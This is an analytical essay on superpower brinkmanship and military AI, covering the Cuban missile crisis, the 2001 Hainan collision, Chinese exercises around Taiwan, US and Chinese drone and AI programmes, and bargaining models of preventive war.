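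Accounts of what happened on board differ. Vadim Orlov, who was serving on B-59, said that the temperature passed 45°C and some men fainted. In his version, summarised in Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow, thought that war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, talked him out of it. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's story of the order controversial. Arkhipov recalled that the worst moment came on the surface, in an account that the National Security Archive (2022) published in English. In a passage quoted by History News Network, he described American planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the submarine and firing more than 300 shells while a searchlight blinded the men on the bridge. Savitsky thought he was under attack until Arkhipov saw that the Americans were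 signalling. Two other officers would have had to confirm an order to fire, so nobody can say how close the torpedo came to being used. Orlov and Arkhipov both describe a captain who misread a signal and a colleague who corrected him.

These events fit surprisingly well with the three dangers that Pauly and McDermott identify. The stray U-2 was an accident, Savitsky nearly lost his self-control, and the officers in Havana acted without their leader's permission. In each case, someone could still stop the situation from getting worse.

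Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both men gave way, but for decades the public knew only part of the bargain. The Cipher Brief attributes the result to "overwhelming US strategic power", which is close to Kroenig's view. A HistoryNet article argues that the real danger came from incidents like the stray U-2, not from the confrontation between the leaders. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that Anderson's death may have helped prevent a nuclear war.

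Some direct evidence supports that idea. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the shoot-down had increased the pressure on his brother to respond with force. Khrushchev complained in his letter the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken the stray plane for a nuclear bomber. Both governments were clearly frightened by events they had not chosen, and they settled within hours. But Khrushchev also had other reasons to settle. He faced an invasion force near Cuba that he could not match, and he had an offer that let him show a gain at home. The crisis began as brinkmanship, with Kennedy raising the risk on purpose, but by the end the risk was still rising even though both leaders were trying to reduce it.

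### The argument about July 1914

Calling 27 October a near miss assumes that a great war can begin without anyone deliberately starting it. July 1914 was long the standard example. In the familiar story, after the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne, rigid mobilisation plans and railway timetables pulled Europe's powers into a war none of them wanted.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputed that story in 1990, arguing that the theory of inadvertent war depends "to a quite extraordinary degree" on one interpretation of one episode, and that the interpretation is wrong. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) summarises his account, in which the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace after weeks of stressful negotiations and let events take their course. For Trachtenberg this was "an abdication of control" by a chancellor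 who could have acted and chose not to.

Two political scientists, Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen, debated the point with Trachtenberg in the same journal in 1991, and historians still disagree about it. The main objection to his reading is that war plans can narrow leaders' choices without removing them. Germany's plan required it to attack through Belgium almost as soon as it mobilised, so once Russia had mobilised, the German government believed it had very little time left for diplomacy. Trachtenberg's answer is that the leaders understood this beforehand and therefore knew what mobilisation meant. Both sides may be partly right, since leaders did choose war, but they did so under a deadline that their own generals had built into the plans.

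Other scholars in the 2023 exchange doubt that the risk of losing control matters much. Joshua Rovner suggests that threats that leave something to chance may produce neither concessions nor escalation. Janice Gross Stein points to Ukraine, where Washington answered Russian nuclear threats by warning that it would meet a nuclear attack with severe conventional force. She thinks such discipline can bring more influence than recklessness. The Cuban missile crisis counts against Rovner on concessions, because Khrushchev does seem to have been frightened. It proves less about escalation than people often claim. Leaders and officers kept every incident on 27 October from escalating, as Trachtenberg would expect, but a different officer on B-59 might not have done so.

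### The collision near Hainan, April 2001

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3, a four-engined propeller plane that collects radio and radar signals, was flying about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. Two Chinese J-8 fighters followed it. One of the pilots, Wang Wei, flew within a few metres of the American plane, and on another approach he hit its outer left propeller. His fighter broke up and he died. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained control. He landed without permission at Lingshui, a military airfield on Hainan, after the crew's distress calls went unanswered. The crew tried to destroy secret equipment and documents in the time they had, but only partly succeeded.

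Neither government wanted a collision. Beijing said that the American plane had suddenly veered into the fighter, while Washington said that its plane had been flying straight on autopilot. Washington had already complained in December 2000 that Chinese pilots were coming too close, and an American crew had filmed Wang doing so on an earlier flight. Hymans and colleagues recall that Schelling called the buzzing of aircraft the purest real-life example he could think of for a threat that leaves something to chance. The close passes were brinkmanship if Chinese leaders ordered them as a way to stop the surveillance flights, but no public record shows whether leaders gave such an order.

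The two governments were slow to talk. The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, spent the day trying to reach Chinese officials and got his first meeting, with an assistant foreign minister, about twelve hours after the collision. American diplomats did not see the crew until the night of 3 April. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, but Beijing also depended on its officers on Hainan for an account of what had happened, and they had good reason to blame the Americans.

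Beijing demanded an apology and an end to the surveillance flights, while President George W. Bush demanded the return of the crew and the plane. On 11 April, Prueher delivered a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the plane's entering Chinese airspace and landing without verbal clearance. The letter did not apologise for the flight or accept blame for the collision. Chinese officials translated "very sorry" with a phrase closer to an apology, and Washington did not contest the translation. The crew left the next day. US surveillance flights resumed in May, and a chartered Russian cargo plane carried the dismantled EP-3 home in July.

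Each side could therefore tell its public that it had held firm. China got an expression of regret and time to inspect the aircraft, but the flights continued. The outcome also owed a lot to luck. Because the crew survived, both governments had something to negotiate about, and no commander had to decide within minutes whether to shoot. If Osborn had not regained control, the 24 Americans aboard would have died, and there would have been no agreed account of the cause.

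### Chinese exercises around Taiwan since 1995

China's leaders have kept much closer control of the risks they create around Taiwan. In June 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited his old university in the United States, on a visa that Beijing had expected Washington to refuse. China responded with military exercises, including missile firings in July 1995 and again in March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election. It fired ten missiles in total, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *A Preliminary Assessment of PLARF’s 2022 August Missile Tests* (2022). Beijing wanted Lee to stop seeking recognition abroad and voters to desert him. President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and Lee won with 54% of the vote. The two sides were mostly signalling and never came near to fighting, because China had announced its target zones in advance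 and the carriers stayed out of the strait in March.

In August 2022 Beijing wanted Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, to cancel a visit to Taiwan. Before she arrived, it put forces on high alert and flew drones over one of Taiwan's outlying islands. Her plane took a longer route that avoided the Chinese exercises and landed on 2 August. Two days later China fired 11 ballistic missiles into the sea around Taiwan, by its own count and Taiwan's. Japan counted nine, estimated that at least four had crossed the island, and said that five had landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone, according to *Tracking the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2022) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Taiwan's government played down the overflight, noting that the missiles had passed more than 100 kilometres up, above its airspace.

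Keegan and Churchman (2022) conclude in *China-Taiwan Relations* that the Chinese, Taiwanese and US militaries all avoided encounters that might have provoked a confrontation. During the main exercises, Chinese ships and aircraft stayed outside the territorial waters and airspace of Taiwan's main island. The United States postponed a routine test of an intercontinental missile and sent no warships through the strait until 28 August. China failed to stop the visit, but its flights across the median line soon became normal. Earlier that year, Chinese aircraft had entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, a buffer beyond its territorial airspace, about three times a day. In the week of the visit, the average was nearly 26.

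Since then China has held five large named exercises. The aircraft and ship figures come from the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations*, which adds up daily counts from Taiwan's defence ministry, so a ship that stayed for two days is counted twice.

| Exercise | Date | Flights | Warships | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Sword | April 2023 | 232 | 32 | President Tsai Ing-wen met the US House speaker in California |
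| Joint Sword-2024A | May 2024 | 111 | 46 | President Lai Ching-te took office |
| Joint Sword-2024B | October 2024 | 153 | 14 | Lai gave a National Day speech |
| Strait Thunder-2025A | April 2025 | 135 | 38 | Lai had called China a "foreign hostile force" |
| Justice Mission 2025 | December 2025 | 210 | 48 | Washington approved $11.1 billion in arms for Taiwan |

*Creeping Closer* (Reed, Connell and Walberg) interprets this series as China's attempt to make large exercises a known punishment for particular American and Taiwanese acts. The best evidence that this works may come from October 2025, when many observers expected a "Strait Thunder-2025B" exercise after Lai's National Day speech. Lai left out the claim that China and Taiwan are "not subordinate to each other", and no exercise followed, according to *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin,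 Hart and colleagues, 2026). But Lai may have had other reasons for leaving it out, and the Trump administration was also keeping some distance from Taipei at the time.

In Justice Mission 2025, China moved closer to Taiwan in some ways but left out some of the riskiest acts of 2022. Five of the eight exercise zones reached into Taiwan's territorial waters, but Reed and colleagues found that no Chinese ship entered those waters. Ten of the 27 Chinese rockets reportedly fell within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan's baseline, the closest on record. No ballistic missiles flew over the island, and no aircraft carrier took part. China has also kept up the pressure between named exercises, and this is encroachment because each increase soon becomes the new normal. From May 2024 to December 2025, flights into Taiwan's air defense identification zone averaged 319 a month, more than double the earlier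 rate.

The latest case is harder to classify. In early November 2026, China massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels across the region without announcing an exercise, according to a senior Taiwanese security official cited in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say* (Lee and Blanchard, 2026). The official said the forces had simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities and a submarine had test-fired an intercontinental missile onto the Chinese mainland. The official compared Beijing to a robber who keeps his gun in his coat pocket, so that the bank teller is scared but nobody calls the police. China called its aircraft carrier's activity routine and said it was aimed at no one.

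*PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M’Ba and Ho, 2026) describes the operation as one of China's largest exercises in the Indo-Pacific. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks it was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. Activity close to Taiwan was high but not extraordinary. Connell reports 49 Chinese aircraft on 2 November, the most on any day of 2026, and an average of fewer than eight warships a day for the month. Even if the Taiwanese official is right, the operation was intimidation and poor brinkmanship, because Beijing made no public demand and Taipei therefore could not know what concession would have ended the pressure.

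Some writers use "brinkmanship" more loosely. *Contained, Enplaned and Restrained*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, counts China's militarisation of reefs, ramming of fishing boats and cyber attacks as brinkmanship because they all raise the risk of conflict. By that definition, nearly everything China does at sea would qualify. Chinese strategists also do not separate deterrence from compellence as Western strategists do. Their term *weishe* covers both, and Carraway (2026), in *Weishe on the Water*, applies it to weapons displays, exercises, deployments and closures of sea areas. Beijing may therefore not think of a given exercise as one or the other. But the stricter meaning of brinkmanship is more useful for judging danger, because a state that wants its rival to fear an accident will accept risks that a state merely sending a message tries to avoid.

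### Patterns in a small sample

In most of these crises, no leader had ordered the acts that came closest to starting a fight. When people died, governments did not retaliate. Kennedy waited after Anderson's death, and Beijing responded to Wang's with demands and a long negotiation. Settlements also tended to be vague or partly secret, which let each side make concessions without admitting it.

Governments rarely got the main thing they wanted by making threats. China has not taken Quemoy or stopped American surveillance flights, and its missile tests did not keep Lee Teng-hui from winning Taiwan's 1996 presidential election. Kennedy did get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, but in exchange he agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Smaller gains were more common, and China made several of them around Taiwan through steady pressure that never came close to war.

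These patterns rest on very few cases, all of them famous crises that ended without a major war. If each of the six main crises, from 1954–55 to August 2022, had carried a 10% chance of such a war, there would still have been about a 53% chance that all six ended without one. At 25% each, the chance would have been about 18%. We therefore cannot conclude from this record that such crises are safe. The most alarming facts can also take decades to become public. The public first heard Orlov's story about the torpedo in 2002, forty years later, and something similar could have happened off Taiwan in 2022 without anyone outside the two militaries knowing.

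Technology could change several of the conditions that helped contain past crises. Leaders usually had time to think, although the slow communication that gave them time was also dangerous. Kennedy could wait overnight after the shoot-down, and in 2001 nobody had to act during the twelve hours before Prueher's first meeting. People were also present at the critical moments. Arkhipov could look at the American ships and see that they were signalling, and because the EP-3's crew were alive, two angry governments had a reason to negotiate. Having people aboard can also make a crisis more dangerous, as when Wang's death made it harder for Beijing to compromise. Finally, many of the signals were clear. The American escorts stopped three miles from Quemoy, and in 1996 China announced where its missiles would land. But the grenades dropped near B-59 show how easily a signal can look like an attack,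 even when people on both sides are trying to understand it.

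## What each side is building, and whether it is an arms race

How far technology changes those conditions depends on what the two militaries have, and their leaders' talk of an AI "race" is a poor guide to that. Scholars of war use the term "arms race" more narrowly. In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace defined it as two or more states raising military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other rather than domestic reasons. The states also had to be roughly comparable in strength and base their policies heavily on each other's. Wallace considered spending growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation normal, and growth above 10%, which can reach 20 or 25%, a sign of an arms race.

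*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre of CNAS, applied this definition and found no AI arms race. Bloomberg Government had estimated US military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. The US budget request for 2027 is so much larger that the definition is worth applying again. To meet it, both sides must be arming unusually fast, and each must be doing so because of the other. Much of what they have announced does not exist yet, so any assessment has to separate weapons in use from prototypes and plans.

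### American drones

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told the *Washington Post* in June 2024 that he wanted to use them to "turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape." Uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines would attack a Chinese invasion fleet as soon as it began to cross, giving other US forces about a month to arrive.

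Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline, not thousands. Defense One (2026) attributes the shortfall to the lack of steady funding and of a permanent home in the Pentagon. The Pentagon dissolved the programme in late 2025 and gave its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The "hellscape" is therefore still a plan. DefenseScoop (2026) noted in April that officials had said little about what DAWG has achieved.

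DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Only $1 billion of that request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by simple majority. In April, Breaking Defense thought the prospects for such bills were dim because Democrats might win a chamber of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027.

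In October, Defence Secretary Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion in reconciliation money. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion. But Breaking Defense's account came from a Pentagon budget briefing, and the sums are so similar that they probably refer to the same money.

Oliverio's breakdown of the $53.6 billion includes less AI than the headlines suggest. About $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion would go to stopping enemy drones and $13.5 billion to getting supplies through under attack. "Collaborative autonomy", or drones working together, would get $4.5 billion, about 8% of the total. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of all the department's uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance, so some of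 the apparent 240-fold increase must come from relabeling existing work.

Oliverio reports that Hegseth forecasts the Pentagon will have hundreds of thousands of "one-way attack systems" in 2026 and eventually millions. These are drones that fly into a target and explode. US Central Command used one type, the LUCAS, in combat for the first time in February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran. Such drones are not necessarily autonomous weapons, since many fly to coordinates that a person has chosen.

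The US military is also reorganising. In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of 1 October 2027 and an interim team called Project Agincourt, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress still has to pass the necessary legislation, but it seems receptive. In June, a Senate committee had proposed a similar four-star command in its draft defence bill, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. House lawmakers also used a draft bill to press the Navy for a clear strategy on drone boats, according to Williams (2026), in *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster*.

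The United States is testing uncrewed combat aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. The Air Force has talked of eventually buying about 1,000 such aircraft.

Software moves faster than any of this. Since December 2025 the Pentagon has given its staff commercial chatbots through the website GenAI.mil, and in January 2026 Hegseth told the department in an AI strategy to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Lawfare quotes his reasoning that in military AI "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want.

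### Maven and the war with Iran

The most important American system already in use is Maven. It began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to find objects in drone video. The current version, built by Palantir, puts satellite images, video, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map and marks possible targets. It then helps officers match each target to a weapon and send the proposed strike to a commander. Maven is a decision-support system, so a person still formally approves each attack.

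The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This shows that American forces can now handle very large numbers of targets in a day. Planners had presumably prepared many of the strikes in advance, so the time officers spent considering each one can't be worked out from this figure.

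It is much weaker evidence about accuracy. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to *Newsweek*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). At the time, Maven reportedly used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

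The explanations are compatible. If an old record still listed the school as a military building, software could have processed the record as designed and passed the error along faster. But without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether a slower process would have caught it.

The war with Iran is also an imperfect guide to a fight over Taiwan. Maven produced 1,000 targets in a day against Iran, but it needs satellites, data links and communications, which Chinese doctrine calls for attacking first. Against China, it might produce far fewer targets or rely on outdated data.

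### China's "intelligentized" force

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation gives armies engines and armour, "informatization" connects them through networks, and "intelligentization" adds AI throughout the force. CNAS describes intelligentization as an effort to gain an edge on the United States. China's stated goal for 2027 is to speed up all three together, so officials do not consider the older stages finished. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", so that China could "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

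The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), identifies China's "core operational concept" as multidomain precision warfare, a plan to find and attack weak points in the American network. Chinese writings began describing it that way in 2021. By the end of 2024, China already had some of the sensors the plan needs in orbit, with more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance, 67 of them launched that year. It was also investing in automatic detection and tracking from low orbit. The report also judges that China is almost certainly working to add AI to its war games.

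China's surveillance drones are clearly in service, since Taiwan and Japan track them every month. The drone that flew over Pratas in January was a WZ-7, and USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes that it flew too high for the island's air defences to reach. The bulletin also describes Chinese drones broadcasting false identities, a simple deception that doesn't require AI.

Combat drones are harder to assess. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released film of a GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed attack aircraft, flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. Two months earlier, a parade in Beijing had included several new types of uncrewed combat aircraft and two very large uncrewed submarines on trailers. Displaying an airframe or hull in a parade does not show that it works. The Sichuan, an assault ship with a catapult that analysts expect to launch drones, began sea trials in November 2025. Two next-generation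 fighter prototypes, first flown in December 2024, are further from service. The Department of War expects such aircraft to guide uncrewed ones in combat and to be operational by 2035.

China is preparing to defend against drones as well as use them. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update* (2026) reports that in July, Chinese state television showed air defence units practising against slow, low-flying targets that resembled long-range attack drones. The institute traces this to Russia's experience in Ukraine, but the same training would be useful against Paparo's plan.

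The clearest evidence on Chinese military AI comes from procurement notices. Two committees of the US House of Representatives collected notices that name commercial models, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises them. Most of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers.

| Date of notice | What the Chinese military asked for | Models named |
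|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Help writing software and AI agents, with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A range for practising "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" of computer networks | DeepSeek |

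A notice records what a buyer wanted, but not whether it arrived or worked. The committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. They did report that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the company and the unit, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

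Chinese military researchers also use American models indirectly. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found researchers training their own systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Papers and patents are early-stage evidence too, and academics everywhere have reasons to make their work sound useful to the military.

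Corruption also makes it harder for foreign analysts to tell from procurement notices what China's armed forces have acquired, because even the Central Military Commission, which runs those forces, may not be sure. Beijing removed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, in 2023, and the Department of War thinks the cause was probably corruption in weapons buying. In the July speech, Xi was still demanding better supervision of major projects.

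### Computing power and models

The United States has a large lead in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, not the two countries' total capacity, but the chip shortage affects every Chinese developer.

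The gap in models is much smaller. Until early 2025, most analysts put China years behind. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it said rivalled OpenAI's models and had cost only $6 million to train. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* explains that this figure left out chips, data centres and salaries. Even so, the figure made analysts reassess the gap. A House committee soon put the American lead at closer to three months than 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.

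In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in a joint report with the House's China committee that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Its main example is a Zhipu model that an American developer tested in September. The model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is impressive, and it is alarming because Zhipu's model is free to download, but it still represents a lag of five months, close to the earlier estimate of six. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), so comparisons of public models may understate their lead.

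The committee attributes much of the apparent Chinese progress to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation only one of several factors. This matters for forecasting because developers who mostly copy will tend to stay a few months behind, while those who also innovate could catch up.

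Neither gap translates directly into military strength. A drone's target-recognition software has to run on a small chip, and a headquarters can run DeepSeek on a few servers. Computing power matters more when a military wants thousands of AI agents working at once, for example to search an opponent's networks for flaws, and the American advantage there could be considerable.

### Spending, motives and Scharre's objection

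Both sides are clearly arming, which meets the first part of Wallace's test. The evidence on spending growth is mixed. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* puts Chinese defence spending, adjusted for inflation, at $86 billion in 2006 and $335 billion in 2025. That is growth of about 7.4% a year, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race. China's economy grew at a similar pace over most of the period, so the military's share of it changed little.

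American spending would easily cross the threshold if Congress approved the full request. The 2027 request is $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the year before, according to DroneXL (2026). But $350 billion of that was to come from reconciliation, and Pentagon officials described much of this money as a one-time increase. Without it, the request is only about 9% above the previous year, before adjusting for inflation. Nobody publishes a comparable Chinese figure for drones or AI, so the most dramatic American number can't be compared with China's spending.

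Wallace also required rivals of roughly comparable strength. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) calculated in *Estimating China's Defense Spending* that China would spend about $471 billion in 2024, twice its official budget but only 36% of comparable American spending. They criticise estimates of $700 billion as badly exaggerated. The two countries look much closer on equipment alone. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports an estimate by a consultancy, the Long Term Strategy Group, that China spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. Both estimates can be true because the United States spends so much on pay, health care and operations around the world.

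Motives are the hardest part of deciding whether this is an arms race. China's armed forces measure themselves against a "strong enemy", meaning the United States, and train against units that copy American equipment and tactics. On the American side, Kavanagh (2026), in *Costs of Militarized Rivalry with China*, counts missile defence, intelligence collection and aid to Asian allies among the growing costs of the rivalry. Yet Hegseth justified the new drone command mainly by pointing to Ukraine, and Chinese planners are studying the same war. Two militaries that learn the same lesson from that war will buy similar weapons even if neither is reacting to the other. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading AI companies are mostly competing for customers, and adds that revenue and market share are better measures of their success than anything military. Chan (2026), an analyst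 at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Beijing aims to spread AI through the whole economy, not to be first to build an AI that matches humans at everything.

Chinese officials and scholars say that Washington is the one racing. A 2021 Chinese government position paper urged major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. In September 2026 Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and said that China would never let any country dominate the technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). The Department of War finds a similar view in Chinese military texts, whose writers see China as the weaker side and think that Washington needs an outside enemy to distract from its problems at home.

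Some of this is fair, since the United States spends far more and its defence secretary openly calls military AI a race. But a state that was only catching up would not need to prepare to take Taiwan, and the procurement notices show China "militarising" its own commercial models in the way Gao complains of. Both governments probably believe they are responding to the other. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind.

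Scharre thinks this describes military AI better than an arms race does. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", won by the military whose organisational culture lets it use the technology. There is good evidence for his view. The Qwen models that China's military wanted for a command system come from the same family that Airbnb uses for customer support, so access to them gives nobody much of an advantage. Replicator struggled although the United States had the money and the engineers. China has a similar problem, because software that lets junior officers make more decisions fits badly with a party that wants tight control.

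Scharre's spending argument has held up less well. Budgets were always a poor measure of AI, because private companies pay for most of the research and a military can buy the result cheaply. Under a definition based on numbers of weapons, which some scholars prefer, the situation would also look different if either side built millions of drones. Even so, AI as a whole does not meet Wallace's test, and drones would meet it only if Congress paid for Hegseth's plans and China answered with a similar surge.

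Scharre warned that the competition could be dangerous even without an arms race. Each side might automate more just to keep up with the other's speed, leaving humans with less control over the fighting and neither side with any gain. He also warned that militaries afraid of falling behind might skip tests, as they have done even without a race. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000, that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

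## When an AI lead, or the fear of losing one, becomes a reason to force a crisis

Military AI can lead governments to start a confrontation sooner, even if it never causes an arms race. Leaders who think the balance of power will soon shift have a reason to force a dispute now that they could otherwise have left alone for decades. Their reasoning depends on whether they think their state is ahead, think it is falling behind, or fear for its nuclear forces.

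### Using a lead before it fades

A state that is ahead might force a crisis for these reasons:

1. Its leaders believe that AI gives their forces an advantage.
2. They expect the rival to catch up soon.
3. They can use the advantage to gain something that will outlast it, such as control of an island.
4. They think the gain is worth the added risk of war.

The third step fits China better than the United States. Beijing wants to change the situation around Taiwan, while Washington mainly wants to preserve it and so has little to gain by exploiting a temporary lead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House essay collection, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of China using advanced AI to disable US forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

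A leading state might also act to protect its lead. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study by the research organisation RAND, concludes that a preventive attack is unlikely. But it finds that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, than to stop a rival from getting one. This finding is uncomfortable for Washington because the United States is more likely than China to have that monopoly.

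The main objection is that a secret advantage is hard to use to win a concession. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the example of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan had better intelligence and a stronger army than most outsiders realised. It could not use these facts to get a compromise, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed explanation would have helped them prepare.

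Beijing would have the same problem if it had software that could blind American radars. If it demonstrated the software, American engineers would start fixing the flaw it exploits, but if it kept the software secret, Washington would not know it had a reason to back down. An advantage like this is of little use for brinkmanship, which depends on a danger the rival can see, but it is much more useful for a surprise attack.

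The lead may also disappear before anyone can use it. American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones, and as Replicator showed, getting new weapons to the forces can take much longer than that.

### Acting before the gap grows

A state that is falling behind has a different set of reasons:

1. Its leaders expect AI to make their rival much stronger soon.
2. They expect the stronger rival to demand more.
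3. They cannot trust the rival's promise to hold back.
4. They can stop the change, or secure something lasting before it happens.
5. They think that acting now is less dangerous than waiting.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why the promise can fail even though both sides would be better off if it held. It uses bargaining models in which neither side is mistaken about the other. Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100 points, and each would lose 5 points by fighting, whoever wins. Each has a 50% chance of winning today, but the rival's new AI systems will soon cut one state's chance to 30%.

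| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning today | 50% | 50% |
| Expected result of fighting today | 45 | 45 |
| Chance of winning after the shift | 30% | 70% |
| Expected result of fighting after the shift | 25 | 65 |

Today, any split that gives each side more than 45 is better for both than war, so the rising state would be willing to promise its rival 46 points forever. But after the shift the rising state can get 65 by fighting, so it will leave its rival no more than 35. The declining state expects 45 from fighting today and at most 35 from waiting, so it attacks. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know that they couldn't rely on it once the rising state was dominant.

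In this simple version, the declining state attacks because its chance of winning falls by 20 points, more than the 10 points the two sides together would lose by fighting. If each side would lose 15 points by fighting, a peaceful deal would be possible. In Powell's models, a shift has to be rapid as well as large to cause war, because a rising state can offset a slow shift with concessions along the way.

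The harm from a nuclear war would far exceed anything Washington or Beijing could win, so this reasoning should not lead either of them to start one. It could still make them accept more risk. In the formula for *r\**, fear of decline lowers *c*, the value of conceding. A state with *w* = 10 and *d* = 90 accepts up to a 10% risk if conceding is worth 0. If conceding also means entering every later dispute from a weaker position, and leaders count that as a loss of 10, then *c* is −10 and the limit doubles to 20%. This applies only if winning the crisis would protect the state from decline, and a Chinese victory in a standoff at Sabina Shoal, for example, would not affect American data centres.

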